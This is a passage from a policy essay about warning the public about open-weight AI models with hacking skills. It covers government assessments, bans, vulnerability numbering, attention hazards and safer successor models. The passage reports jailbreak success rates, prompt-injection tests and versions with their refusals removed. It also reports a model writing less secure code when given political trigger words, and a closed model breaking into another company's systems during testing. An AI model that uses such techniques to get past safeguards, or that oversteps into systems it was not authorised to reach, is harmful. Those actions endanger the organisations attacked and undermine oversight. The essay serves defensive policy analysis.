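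MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues for restrictions. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees that banning open models in general would be "a terrible idea", but objects that the government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude them. Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 after its closed predecessor had broken into another company's systems during testing. MacCarthy argues that being downloadable is no reason to exempt the new version from review, and that a model that fails must be banned because a review means little if the model remains available. The government could enforce the ban through hubs such as Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. MacCarthy accepts that determined criminals might still get the model, as they get illegal guns,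 but expects ordinary companies and users to stay away.

MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng for the opposing view. Peng argues that weights spread around the world within minutes, so a US ban would stop law-abiding American companies and researchers while "bad actors abroad would simply download them." Hugging Face's experience in July strengthens this objection, because a ban on GLM-5.2 would have hurt the defender during the attack and the attacker could have ignored it.

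MacCarthy is more persuasive about unreleased models. A review before release can keep the weights from spreading, at least if the developer is in a country that enforces the review. After release, attackers can turn to file-sharing networks, foreign hubs and rented processors, so the claim that they would have to go through a hub or a large cloud company is too strong. But Peng's argument also proves less than it seems to, because closing the easiest routes would probably still stop some would-be attackers.

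A narrower order could preserve more of the benefit for defenders. For a model like GLM-5.3, a government could legally require companies that sell access to check their customers, and could exempt security teams that run the weights themselves. Foreign providers would still be beyond the order's jurisdiction. MacCarthy proposes addressing this by cooperating with China on narrow, technical dangers such as cyberattacks, and the two governments had planned to begin talks on AI safety in September. An agreement would matter most before the next release, when Beijing could still tell a developer to keep the weights private.

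## What should a public advisory say, and who acts on it?

A government that cannot reach private copies of a model can still tell people about the model. How people can use that information depends on the kind of notice. An assessment measures how capable a model is. A security advisory lists what to patch or block. A product warning advises people to stop or limit their use of a product. The US government's reports on Chinese open-weight models are mostly assessments, so readers have to decide for themselves how to respond.

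### An assessment without instructions

Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, but CAISI published it on 17 July, a month after people could first download the model.

The testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers, so the results describe the files anyone can get and may not match Z.ai's own service. One test was ExploitBench, the exploit-building test that Z.ai later used for GLM-5.3. Its tasks all involve known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, against 38.1% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI tested the closed models without their outer filters to measure the most they could do. An ordinary customer of Anthropic or OpenAI would therefore get less help with hacking than those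 scores suggest, while anyone running GLM-5.2 can use all of its ability.

To combine several tests into one number, CAISI treats models like students sitting exams of varying difficulty. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

and CAISI looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. On its charts, 400 extra points of ability multiply the odds of success by ten. In May 2026, for example, CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points for overall ability and GPT-5.5 1,260. A gap of 460 points means about 14 times the odds, so on a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. By the same method, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February.

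GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, even when the testers used publicly known jailbreaks. But when they just asked it to build exploits, in ten ExploitBench tasks, it never refused. It had apparently learned in training to recognise criminal wording better than dangerous work. CAISI did not test an abliterated version, in which the model's refusals have been removed, and it described the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

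None of 31 publicly known attacks could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in an email or document to make the model work for an attacker. The same report could therefore reassure a company that wanted to use GLM-5.2 and worry a company that criminals might attack with it, but it contained no advice for either.

### From DeepSeek to Kimi K3

| Model | Weights released | Report published | Topics besides capability |
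|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and two later models | From January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | Hijacking, jailbreaks, Chinese government narratives, cost, downloads |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | Censorship, downloads |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | Cost |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 17 July 2026 | Hijacking, safeguards |
| Kimi K3 | Late July 2026 | 23 July 2026 (updated 12 August) | Refusals during hacking tests |

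The first report came closest to a product warning. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But the announcement did not specify who should stop using DeepSeek. Lutnick also used it to celebrate American dominance in AI, which gives foreign readers a reason to discount the safety findings as well as the promotion.

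The report also came eight months after R1. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the Commerce Department held the results for months because its leaders could not decide what to do.

Publication can be much faster. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot AI announced the model and before the company had published the weights. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended business systems on its own if given initial access. This was the only report in the series to appear while the developer could still have kept the weights private. Moonshot released them within days, so the early warning gave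 defenders little extra time.

An advisory also depends on the office that issues it. Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August 2026 that CAISI had lost two leaders since April, one after four days (Khanna, 2026). Khanna also cited reports that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on Chinese propaganda and that the administration had blocked some of its assessments.

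### Treating the gap as a deadline

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave defenders a more practical figure in July 2026, estimating in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

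GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old, on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer attacks in simulated networks, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. The headline range leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro's weaker result in the main simulated network, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that had not been among the best closed models at hacking. By that measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models. AISI gives the network tests less weight because it has fewer of them. CAISI had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind, but that estimate also covered mathematics, science and general programming.

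A security team can use AISI's estimated gap of four to seven months as a rough deadline. For Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, that meant early August to early November, and the comparable GLM-5.3 came out around the end of August. AISI had cautioned that it could not predict from this estimate whether open models would repeat Claude Mythos Preview's large jump, so the close match may be partly luck.

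AISI told defenders they had only a short time to prepare and repeated the National Cyber Security Centre's advice to improve basic security and use AI in their defences. The advice is sensible but too general to help a team decide which system to fix first.

### A warning that people had to act on

On 10 July 2025 the Czech cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB (2025), issued a warning about DeepSeek's apps and online services, rating the threat "High". Organisations covered by the country's cybersecurity law, such as operators of critical infrastructure, had to include the threat in their risk analyses and take suitable measures. NÚKIB advised people in senior political and public positions to avoid the products, and asked everyone else to consider what information they entered. The government separately gave ministries 30 days to stop using the products.

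Some readers acted on the warning. Charles University's *Prohibition of use of DeepSeek products* cites it as the reason for banning the services on university devices and for work on private devices connected to its network. CSIRT-MU, a security team at another Czech university, turned the warning into technical advice. In its own *Warning*, the team points out that even a model running locally may send data out unless network rules prevent it.

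NÚKIB was worried mainly about data reaching China, so it exempted open models that run locally and cannot contact DeepSeek. The Czech case shows that a clear warning can move institutions away from an online service. It is weaker evidence that a warning would work for downloaded weights, which nobody can recall and which a company may already have built into its own products.

### What CrowdStrike told business users

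Some flaws remain even when a model runs offline. The security company CrowdStrike ran DeepSeek-R1 on its own, without the filters of DeepSeek's app, and gave it 50 programming tasks. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports that 19% of the answers contained vulnerable code. The researchers then added irrelevant details about the client, and the figure rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet.

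The Tibet figure needs some caution because it rests on only 250 answers, with each task requested five times. About 68 of the answers were vulnerable, compared with the 47 or 48 expected at the usual rate. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details, so a gap this large could appear by chance in one or two of them. Its broader finding, that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong makes the code less secure, should be more reliable if it draws on several combinations for each word. CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek intended this and suggests it could be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line.

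CrowdStrike advises companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it. They may also have to check the code it has already written, since replacing DeepSeek-R1, for example, does not repair an insecure payment system that it wrote earlier. Zentera's *How to Respond to a Compromised Open-Weight Model*, a guide from a company that sells software for this purpose, recommends finding every affected copy by its hash and lineage, suspending the programs that use it, and reviewing what the model produced in the meantime.

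A warning that goes only to cloud companies could miss the people who need to act. Many businesses rent a model from a cloud company, and Microsoft's documentation states that models it does not sell directly "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", according to Just Security. The customer is responsible for assessing the risk, though it might expect the cloud company to do so.

A useful notice would give each group of readers something it can do:

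| Reader | What they can do | What they need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Business using the model | Suspend it, test it, recheck its work | Affected files and derivatives, and the conditions that trigger the flaw |
| Hub or hosting provider | Label, restrict or remove it | File hashes and evidence of the danger |
| Organisation the model could attack | Patch or disconnect weak systems | Which software is at risk, and how soon |
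| Government buyer | Change contracts and approved products | Which uses to stop, and by what date |

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gave the third group an idea of how urgent the problem was, but didn't include a list of software. It could also help a buyer compare models, but it didn't provide a standard for what counts as safe enough.

### Why a model doesn't fit the usual numbering system

Advisories about ordinary software usually cite a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, which identifies one flaw. A company can look up the number to see which versions of a program are affected and, usually, which update fixes the flaw. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2021), of the CERT Coordination Center, used a thought experiment to explore what would happen if flaws in machine-learning systems received CVE numbers.

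There may be no fixed version for users to install. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) recommends giving users guidance on how to limit the risk, because a flaw may be inseparable from how a model works, or retraining may cost too much. If the developer does release a corrected model, existing derivatives still have the old flaw.

DeepSeek-R1's flaw spread to a model trained on its output. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training one of Meta's Llama models on R1's answers, and it was often even more sensitive to the political words than R1 was. The smaller model has none of R1's weights, so a search for copies of R1's files would not find it. An advisory that lists affected versions would have to include models trained on R1's output, and their makers may never have disclosed that training.

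NVIDIA argues that a model should almost never get a CVE number. It would reserve them for cases where a flaw is specific to one model and the number would help users find and fix it. Most weaknesses, such as susceptibility to misleading inputs, affect all models. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping CVE numbers for them rare, but the argument is reasonable. A backdoor in one set of weights would probably still qualify.

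A number can also be useful when there is no fix, because it lets a company check whether it uses the affected model. The AI Vulnerability Database already publishes records of this kind. One of them, AVID (2026), names a version of Kimi K2, its developer and a company that hosts it, and reports that the model passed 44 of 56 checks on whether it would write malicious code.

If a model is dangerous because it can hack, the most useful CVE numbers are those for flaws in the software it can attack. The CVE Program has drawn up a pilot for AI companies that discover such flaws faster than its existing procedures can handle.

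### Getting a report to everyone affected

Whoever finds a flaw has to report it before anyone can issue a warning. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a survey of 264 AI companies, found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and other researchers, proposed standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith investigators, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

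In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that lets a researcher fill in one form and send the report to several developers, databases and coordinating bodies. They compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that the forms had 7 to 53 fields. The developers' forms covered only their own products, and recipients rarely passed reports on, so a researcher whose discovery affected five companies might have to report it five times.

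For an open-weight model, the recipients should include hubs, hosting providers and the makers of popular derivatives. A licence can help identify some of them. Just Security reports that Kimi K3's licence requires companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. Moonshot should therefore know its largest commercial hosts, at least those that obey the licence. But a shared form cannot make any recipient respond.

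### Did advisories change what people did?

Apart from bans like Charles University's, there is little evidence that people act on advisories. NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose by nearly 1,000% between January and September 2025, when several governments restricted its services. This does not prove that the restrictions failed, because they mostly covered the app and downloads might have grown even faster without them. A month after release, Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss had at the same age. CAISI's report on Kimi K2 Thinking cannot have caused this, because the figure appears in the report itself. To measure an effect, CAISI would need to keep counting downloads after publication and compare them with those of a similar model it had not written about.

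The closest evidence concerns unsafe files, such as those that could run hidden code when loaded. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) searched public code for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged, and found 3,757 of them (22%) in use across more than 5,000 projects. None of the recurring code patterns it identified included a check on where a model came from or whether it was safe.

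This count was taken at one point in time, so it cannot show how many developers stopped using a model after the flag appeared. Some who kept using one may have judged the risk acceptable, since a file in an unsafe format isn't necessarily malicious. But flagged models were still widely used, even though these flaws endanger the developers themselves. Nguyen and colleagues traced the flagged models into 419 fine-tuned derivatives, 185 software packages and more than 1,200 online applications. People who use these may never see the flag, which is on the original model's page.

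## Do public warnings advertise the model to attackers?

An advisory that reaches a hospital's security team can also reach a criminal who had never heard of the model. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this an attention hazard, meaning that drawing attention to something dangerous can increase the risk even if the information was already public. He argued that there are many ways to do harm, and an attacker has to work out which are worth trying. Hugging Face alone has more than three million public model repositories, so an official report that names the best one for hacking could save a criminal a lot of testing, especially if its assessment is accurate.

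Keeping quiet has risks too. Bostrom adds that clumsy attempts to suppress a subject often backfire, because an adversary who notices them may conclude that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

### The al-Qaeda memo

After the US-led invasion of Afghanistan in 2001, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter bought two computers in Kabul that had apparently belonged to al-Qaeda's military chief, Muhammad Atif. The files included a 15 April 1999 message to Atif from Ayman al-Zawahiri about biological and chemical weapons. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* quotes Zawahiri as writing that al-Qaeda had noticed these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". The enemy had done so, in Zawahiri's account, by voicing concern again and again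 about how little it took to make them. Al-Qaeda started a small weapons programme the next month.

Zawahiri may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population.

George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Osama bin Laden had also called acquiring such weapons a religious duty in 1998, so the group was already looking for them. The memo is therefore better evidence that public warnings influenced which weapons al-Qaeda considered than that they prompted its interest in such weapons.

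The programme also failed. It began with a budget of only $2,000 to $4,000, and the microbiologist Zawahiri recruited could not obtain a disease-causing strain of anthrax. Zawahiri replaced him in 2000, and the invasion forced the group to abandon its laboratory the following year. Learning about anthrax had been easy, but obtaining it and finding qualified people had not. Anyone who hears about an open-weight model can download it, so attention could lead to use much more often, although attackers still need hardware and some skill.

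The warnings that impressed Zawahiri also made the weapons sound easier to produce than they were. An exaggerated advisory could similarly make a model sound more useful to attackers than it is. Claiming that GLM-5.3 lets anybody break into a bank would attract more criminals than accurately reporting that it failed every attempt at ten of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios.

### What attackers do after a flaw becomes public

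Software security has better data, because researchers can count attacks before and after a flaw is announced. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security products. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then looked up when each file had first appeared on a customer's computer. If a file appeared before the flaw became public, attackers had been using a "zero-day", a flaw that defenders generally did not yet know about.

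Researchers found 18 zero-days, software flaws that attackers exploited before public disclosure, from 2008 to 2011. Nobody had previously identified 11 of them as zero-days. Attackers had used the flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure, usually against few targets. Fifteen of the 18 affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers in the data. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew up to 100,000-fold. In a wider set of flaws disclosed in those years, 42% had exploits in circulation within 30 days.

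This is weaker evidence for secrecy than it may seem, because the study counted different malicious files, not successful break-ins. Criminals often repackage one exploit as many files to avoid detection, though Bilge and Dumitras doubt that this explains the whole increase and think other criminals were reusing exploits that had already worked. The method may also miss some early attacks, since it can only find files that Symantec's software was later able to recognise. The study does not show what would have happened if the flaws had stayed secret. Attackers had already exploited them for most of a year, while victims had no patch and no reason to look for an intruder.

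Disclosure helps defenders too, though more slowly. Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, quotes a finding by the cybersecurity agencies of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Attackers have most success with a flaw in the two years after it becomes public, and then it becomes less useful to them. In the 2000s, Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues found that software companies released patches sooner once a flaw was public. They also found that attacks spiked when a company patched a previously secret flaw, then declined.

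Attackers now exploit disclosed flaws much faster. Resilient Cyber's *The Zero Day Clock Is Ticking* describes a collection of 3,515 pairs of flaws and exploits, in which the median time from disclosure to the first observed exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to six days in 2023 and four hours in 2024. Some of this fall may be an artifact, because if the figures are grouped by year of disclosure, late exploits have had less time to appear and raise the median for 2024 than for 2018. The collection also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited. Even so, defenders can no longer count on having a week to install an update.

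These studies apply only partly to models. Announcing a software flaw shows attackers where to look, and often how to attack, when few of them know about it. A warning that a published model is dangerous gives them the name of a tool they could already download. The advertising effect should therefore be smaller than the one Bilge and Dumitras measured, at least for a well-known model.

The benefit to defenders may also be smaller. No patch removes the model's abilities from other people's copies, so its usefulness to attackers will fade only as software in general gets harder to attack or as better models replace it. A warning helps potential victims if it gets them to repair their own systems.

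### When a ban teaches people to get around it

At the end of September 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, China blocked Instagram. Millions of people were in the habit of using it, and many installed virtual private networks (VPNs), which send a user's traffic through another country, to regain access. ChinaFile's *They Can Take Our Freedom, But They Will Never Take Our Instagram* reported that four of China's 50 most popular free apps on 30 September were VPNs. On one forum, users at times posted several new VPN tutorials a minute. According to a summary of later research by Lantern, which develops software for evading censorship, one VPN rose from 1,229th to sixth place among iPhone downloads in a day.

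The VPNs also gave people access to Twitter and Facebook, which China had blocked for years. Hobbs and Roberts, in *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information*, found that previously apathetic users began to discuss the protests and engage with activists, which they call a gateway effect. By 1 November, according to Lantern's summary, Chinese-language Twitter accounts had 33,750 more followers than expected from earlier trends. That is few compared with the millions who had lost Instagram, so most of those users probably did not become politically active on Twitter.

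The protests alone could have increased demand for VPNs. Chang, Hobbs and Roberts (2022) found in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China* that the pandemic also led more people to evade censorship, so a crisis can have this effect without a new ban on a popular app. But the jump in a single day and the tutorials on a forum about Instagram suggest that the block caused much of the increase in 2014.

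An advisory that leaves the model online takes nothing away from users, so it doesn't give them this motive. The study applies more directly to a hub that suddenly deletes a popular model. Businesses and hobbyists who use GLM-5.3 every day might turn to file-sharing sites and foreign hubs, where they could also come across versions that refuse nothing. As with the AACS key, most people spreading copies would mean no harm, but they would make the files easier for others to find. Hobbs and Roberts expect the strongest effect when censorship is sudden and blunt, and according to Lantern's summary, it is also strongest for services that are hard to replace. A government that adds a ban to its warning should therefore expect more publicity than a warning alone would bring, and it can reduce the backlash by first making sure honest users have an alternative.

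### How many new attackers is a warning worth?

A warning is worthwhile if it protects people by more than it attracts attackers, and the formula for counting incidents can show where the balance lies. Suppose that *A* attackers already know about the model and that the warning informs *N* more. An attack succeeds with probability *s*₀ if there is no warning and *s*₁ if there is one. If all attackers make the same number of attempts and each success does the same damage, both of these drop out of the comparison. The warning reduces harm if

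(*A* + *N*) × *s*₁ < *A* × *s*₀

Dividing by *A* × *s*₁ and rearranging gives

*N* / *A* < *s*₀ / *s*₁ − 1

In an invented case, 1,000 attackers make one attempt each and 4% succeed, causing 40 incidents. If a warning cuts the success rate to 3%, it can attract up to 333 new attackers, an increase of 33%, before it does more harm than good. If it cuts the rate only to 3.9%, the limit is 25 new attackers, an increase of less than 3%.

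These success rates depend on how many potential victims do something about the warning. Suppose that those who respond halve their risk and the rest do nothing:

| Targets that halve their risk (invented) | Success rate with the warning | Increase in attackers at which the benefit disappears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 5 | 3.6% | 11% |
| 1 in 2 | 3.0% | 33% |
| All | 2.0% | 100% |

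The table assumes that attackers choose targets at random. If attackers look for the organisations that ignored the warning, the average success rate will fall by less.

Other complications favour warning. People who learn of a model from the news are probably less skilled than those who were already using it. If newcomers succeed only half as often, the warning can attract twice as many of them before it increases the number of successful attacks. Some newcomers would have attacked anyway with an older tool. If that tool would have succeeded 2% of the time, and the warning cuts the model's success rate from 4% to 3%, switching to the model raises each such newcomer's chance of success by only one percentage point. The number of attackers using the model could then double before the benefit of the warning disappeared.

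But some incidents are more serious than others. One capable gang that discovers the model through an advisory and attacks hospitals could do more damage than hundreds of amateurs. Nobody can measure *A* or *N* well for a model that people run privately, so the rule is most useful for showing what officials need to estimate.

### Did the September reports advertise GLM-5.3?

By the time CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, the model's hacking ability was already well known. Axios had covered Z.ai's warning on 14 August. Three days later, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills near the state of the art. When the weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, the model card for *GLM-5.3* had a section headed "Emergent Cyber Capability", where Z.ai wrote that these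 skills had developed faster than expected. Z.ai's figures showed that the ExploitBench score had more than doubled since GLM-5.2.

In the blog post *we have a year to fix security everywhere* (4 September 2026), jyn urged governments and companies to speed up repairs and explained why the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash made this urgent. jyn named and linked to a version with its refusals removed, and estimated that it could run on a computer costing $5,000 to $15,000. That is far cheaper than a server with several data-centre processors, though the estimate relies on compressed weights and desktop machines with a lot of shared memory. These details made the warning more convincing, but they also gave amateur attackers most of what they would need to get started. The link was unnecessary because defenders could have understood the danger without it.

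Attackers could still have learned something from the September reports. CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 above every other open-weight model at hacking, which is the kind of shortcut Bostrom describes. The ranking was also more credible than the developer's own claims, which a sceptical criminal might have dismissed as marketing. Twelve days later Fasano and colleagues publicised how weak the model's safeguards were, but anyone who had read the 4 September post already knew where to find a version without safeguards.

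The more attackers already knew about GLM-5.3 from this earlier publicity, the less the reports had to reduce the success rate to break even. Suppose that 90% of potential attackers knew about the model on 17 September. Even if the reports reached all of the remaining 10%, they would have done more good than harm if they cut the success rate by more than a tenth, for example from 4% to below 3.6%. If only half had known, the reports would have had to cut the success rate by more than half in the same worst case. The true share is unknown, but it was probably high given Z.ai's announcement, the press coverage and the model card.

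It is less clear whether the reports reduced the success rate. If nobody repaired anything because of them, *s*₁ equals *s*₀ and a single new attacker makes the balance negative. The reports also served purposes that the rule does not count, such as informing policy and correcting the developer's figures. But an assessment that recommends no action is hard to justify as protection for potential victims, even if it attracts very few attackers.

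No one seems to have published direct evidence, such as how often GLM-5.3 was downloaded, or discussed on criminal forums, before and after the reports. In early October, Lambert saw little public sign that much had changed, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre later dated a rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. Neither observation separates the effect of the reports from that of the model's release, which came only 20 days before the first report.

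Hugging Face could help settle the question by publishing daily downloads for those months of GLM-5.3 and its derivatives, and of a similar model that no government had written about. Even a clear jump in downloads after 17 or 29 September would not show who the new users were, since security teams also download a model after reading that it is dangerous. To find out whether they included attackers, researchers would need records of criminal forums, where they could look for users citing the reports or asking how to run the model.

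### Ways to warn with less advertising

Warning trusted organisations privately first can give them time to prepare without informing more attackers. This works best before the model is released, as with Project Glasswing and Z.ai's two-week delay, because most criminals don't yet have a model as capable.

Once the weights are public, attackers can use the model while everyone outside the trusted group remains uninformed. Small hospitals, town councils and volunteer software projects are the least likely to be in that group. In the earlier example of 1,000 attackers with a 4% success rate, a private warning that led a tenth of the targets to halve their risk would leave 38 incidents. A public warning that led half of all targets to do the same would leave 36, even if it attracted 200 new attackers. It would result in fewer incidents than the private warning unless it attracted about 267 or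 more.

Private warnings make more sense for software makers, because one company can write a fix that protects millions of customers who never heard the warning. But those customers still have to install the fix. The 4 September post argues that installation is now the hard part, since critical systems often need a technician on site or a carefully staged update to avoid an interruption. Their operators need to hear about the danger early enough to plan. The more people officials tell in private, the more likely the warning is to leak, and a leaked warning can attract more attention than a public one.

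An advisory can explain what a model can do without giving the prompts, jailbreaks or exploit code. In an account of Irregular's tests, Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 used access to one application to reach internal services, worked across several machines, automated remote desktop sessions, and wrote and repaired its own scripts for extracting data. The account includes no commands for an attacker to copy, but defenders can conclude that they need to watch internal networks as well as the outer firewall.

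Other experts then find it harder to check the claim. Without Irregular's review of the transcripts, for example, readers would not have known how often remembered code had helped GLM-5.3 to find planted flaws. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so the problem affects any warning that relies on scores from such tests. CAISI or an independent laboratory could share transcripts with vetted researchers and publish only the conclusions, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies, and small security firms may again miss out.

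Withholding methods also protects less when the attacker has the model. A criminal without a published exploit can ask GLM-5.3 to write one, although it may take many attempts. It is still sensible to leave out working code, because most readers don't need it and publishing it would save attackers that effort.

Officials could warn that some open models can now build browser exploits, without saying which. This is enough for organisations that might be attacked, because they need the same updates whichever model the attacker uses. Anthropic's announcement in April was partly a warning of this kind, since the company said such abilities would soon spread beyond its own model.

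A vague notice is much less useful to a business deciding whether to stop using a particular model, or to a hub deciding what to remove. It also does little to slow an attacker if public rankings already show which model is best. By 4 September, anyone comparing CyberGym scores could have found GLM-5.3 at the top.

Leaving out the name makes more sense for an obscure derivative. If only 20 criminals know of one, a warning that cuts their success rate from 4% to 3% stops being worthwhile once it attracts seven more, which a single news story could do. It is better to send the name and file hashes privately to hubs and hosting providers, and to publish advice that applies to all such models. Businesses that use the derivative without knowing its dangers would then not see it named in a public warning, so warnings should still name any model that contains a backdoor or malware. Such a model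 mainly endangers its own users, who need the exact name, and criminals gain little from knowing it.

If a company announces a flaw and releases the patch together, defenders can act immediately. Exploits now appear within hours, so announcing the details even a few days before the patch could expose users to attacks. But long delays are also dangerous because attackers may already be using the flaw, as they did for an average of 312 days in Bilge and Dumitras's data.

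A dangerous model has no single fix to wait for. Z.ai reported flaws in hundreds of projects, and if officials had waited for every affected company to release an update before giving any warning, they might never have given one. Officials can instead issue a general notice right away, advising organisations to install updates faster, check their backups and disconnect systems they cannot repair. They can then publish the details of each flaw when its patch is ready. Attackers can still compare the old and new versions of a program to work out what the patch repaired, so the organisations that update most slowly are exposed from the day the fix comes out.

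## Can a safer successor draw users away?

Most people who use an open-weight model have no interest in its dangerous abilities and will switch if another model is better, cheaper or easier to run. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that developers release a safer successor to make the old model obsolete. This needs no court order, and it gives honest users a new option without taking away the old one. But anyone who wants the dangerous ability has a reason to keep using the old model.

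Suppose 100,000 people use a model and 1,000 of them are malicious. A successor attracts 90% of the ordinary users but only 10% of the malicious ones. The old model's user count falls by 89%, to 10,800, but 900 of the 1,000 malicious users remain. A developer who judged success by total downloads would badly overestimate the reduction in harm.

If ordinary users switch to a safer successor, the old model can become harder for attackers to use. Hosting providers need enough paying customers to justify running a large model on expensive processors, and volunteers may stop updating the software that supports it. Attackers who rent access may then have to switch too, but those with a private copy will be mostly unaffected because the old software keeps working. Removing the old model from hubs also becomes less disruptive, because fewer honest users still depend on it.

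### Stable Diffusion 2.0

Stability AI tried something close to this in November 2022, when it released version 2.0 of its image generator Stable Diffusion, a month after version 1.5. It had filtered sexual images, labelled NSFW ("not safe for work"), out of the new version's training data. A model that can draw both children and sexual content can combine them. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* quotes the company's founder, Emad Mostaque: "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model."

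According to Meyer's *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (2022), Stable Diffusion 2.0 made larger and noticeably better pictures. But it was worse at several things people had used the old version for. Stability AI had replaced the text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers, and the new one recognized fewer names of celebrities and artists. Users could no longer imitate the fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski by adding his name to a prompt. PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022) quotes the complaint that "they have nerfed the model", meaning weakened it. A community project called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions.

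The filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people, which made it harder to generate good images of people. Stability AI acknowledged this in *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), which announced version 2.1 about two weeks after 2.0. To make 2.1, the company loosened the filter so that it still removed adult content but made fewer mistakes, then trained 2.0 further on the newly filtered data.

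Version 2.1 was still safer than 1.5. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, collected 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images, most of them sexual, and ran each one ten times on three versions. On average, an automatic checker flagged 20.9% of the images from 1.5, 14.4% from 2.1 and 11.3% from SDXL, a larger version released in July 2023. Version 2.1 could still produce nudes in response to some prompts about art. Wu and colleagues did not test 2.0, so their figures don't show how much the looser filter in 2.1 reduced safety.

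Many users stayed with Stable Diffusion 1.5 anyway. Two years later, Hawkins and colleagues found that 1.5 and SDXL were the most popular versions on Hugging Face. Together they had 5 million downloads a month, most of them for 1.5. *Economies of Open Intelligence*, a study of Hugging Face's download records, ranks models posted between August 2024 and August 2025. Two re-uploaded copies of 1.5, which counted as new models, had 2.4% and 1.1% of the downloads. Their combined share was larger than that of the top single model, DeepSeek-R1, which had 2.8%. Some of these downloads probably came from software that fetches the model automatically.

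Hardware costs are unlikely to explain why people preferred 1.5 to 2.1, because the main network has about 860 million weights in both. Add-ons probably mattered more. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (Wagner and Cetinic, 2025) found that LoRAs and similar add-ons made up 94% of what people had shared on Civitai. Each add-on works only with a compatible base model. Version 1.5 represents each piece of a prompt as 768 numbers and version 2.0 as 1,024, so anyone who switched had to give up their add-ons and wait for new ones. In January 2025, the site's most downloaded add-on, with 594,253 downloads, was still one for 1.5.

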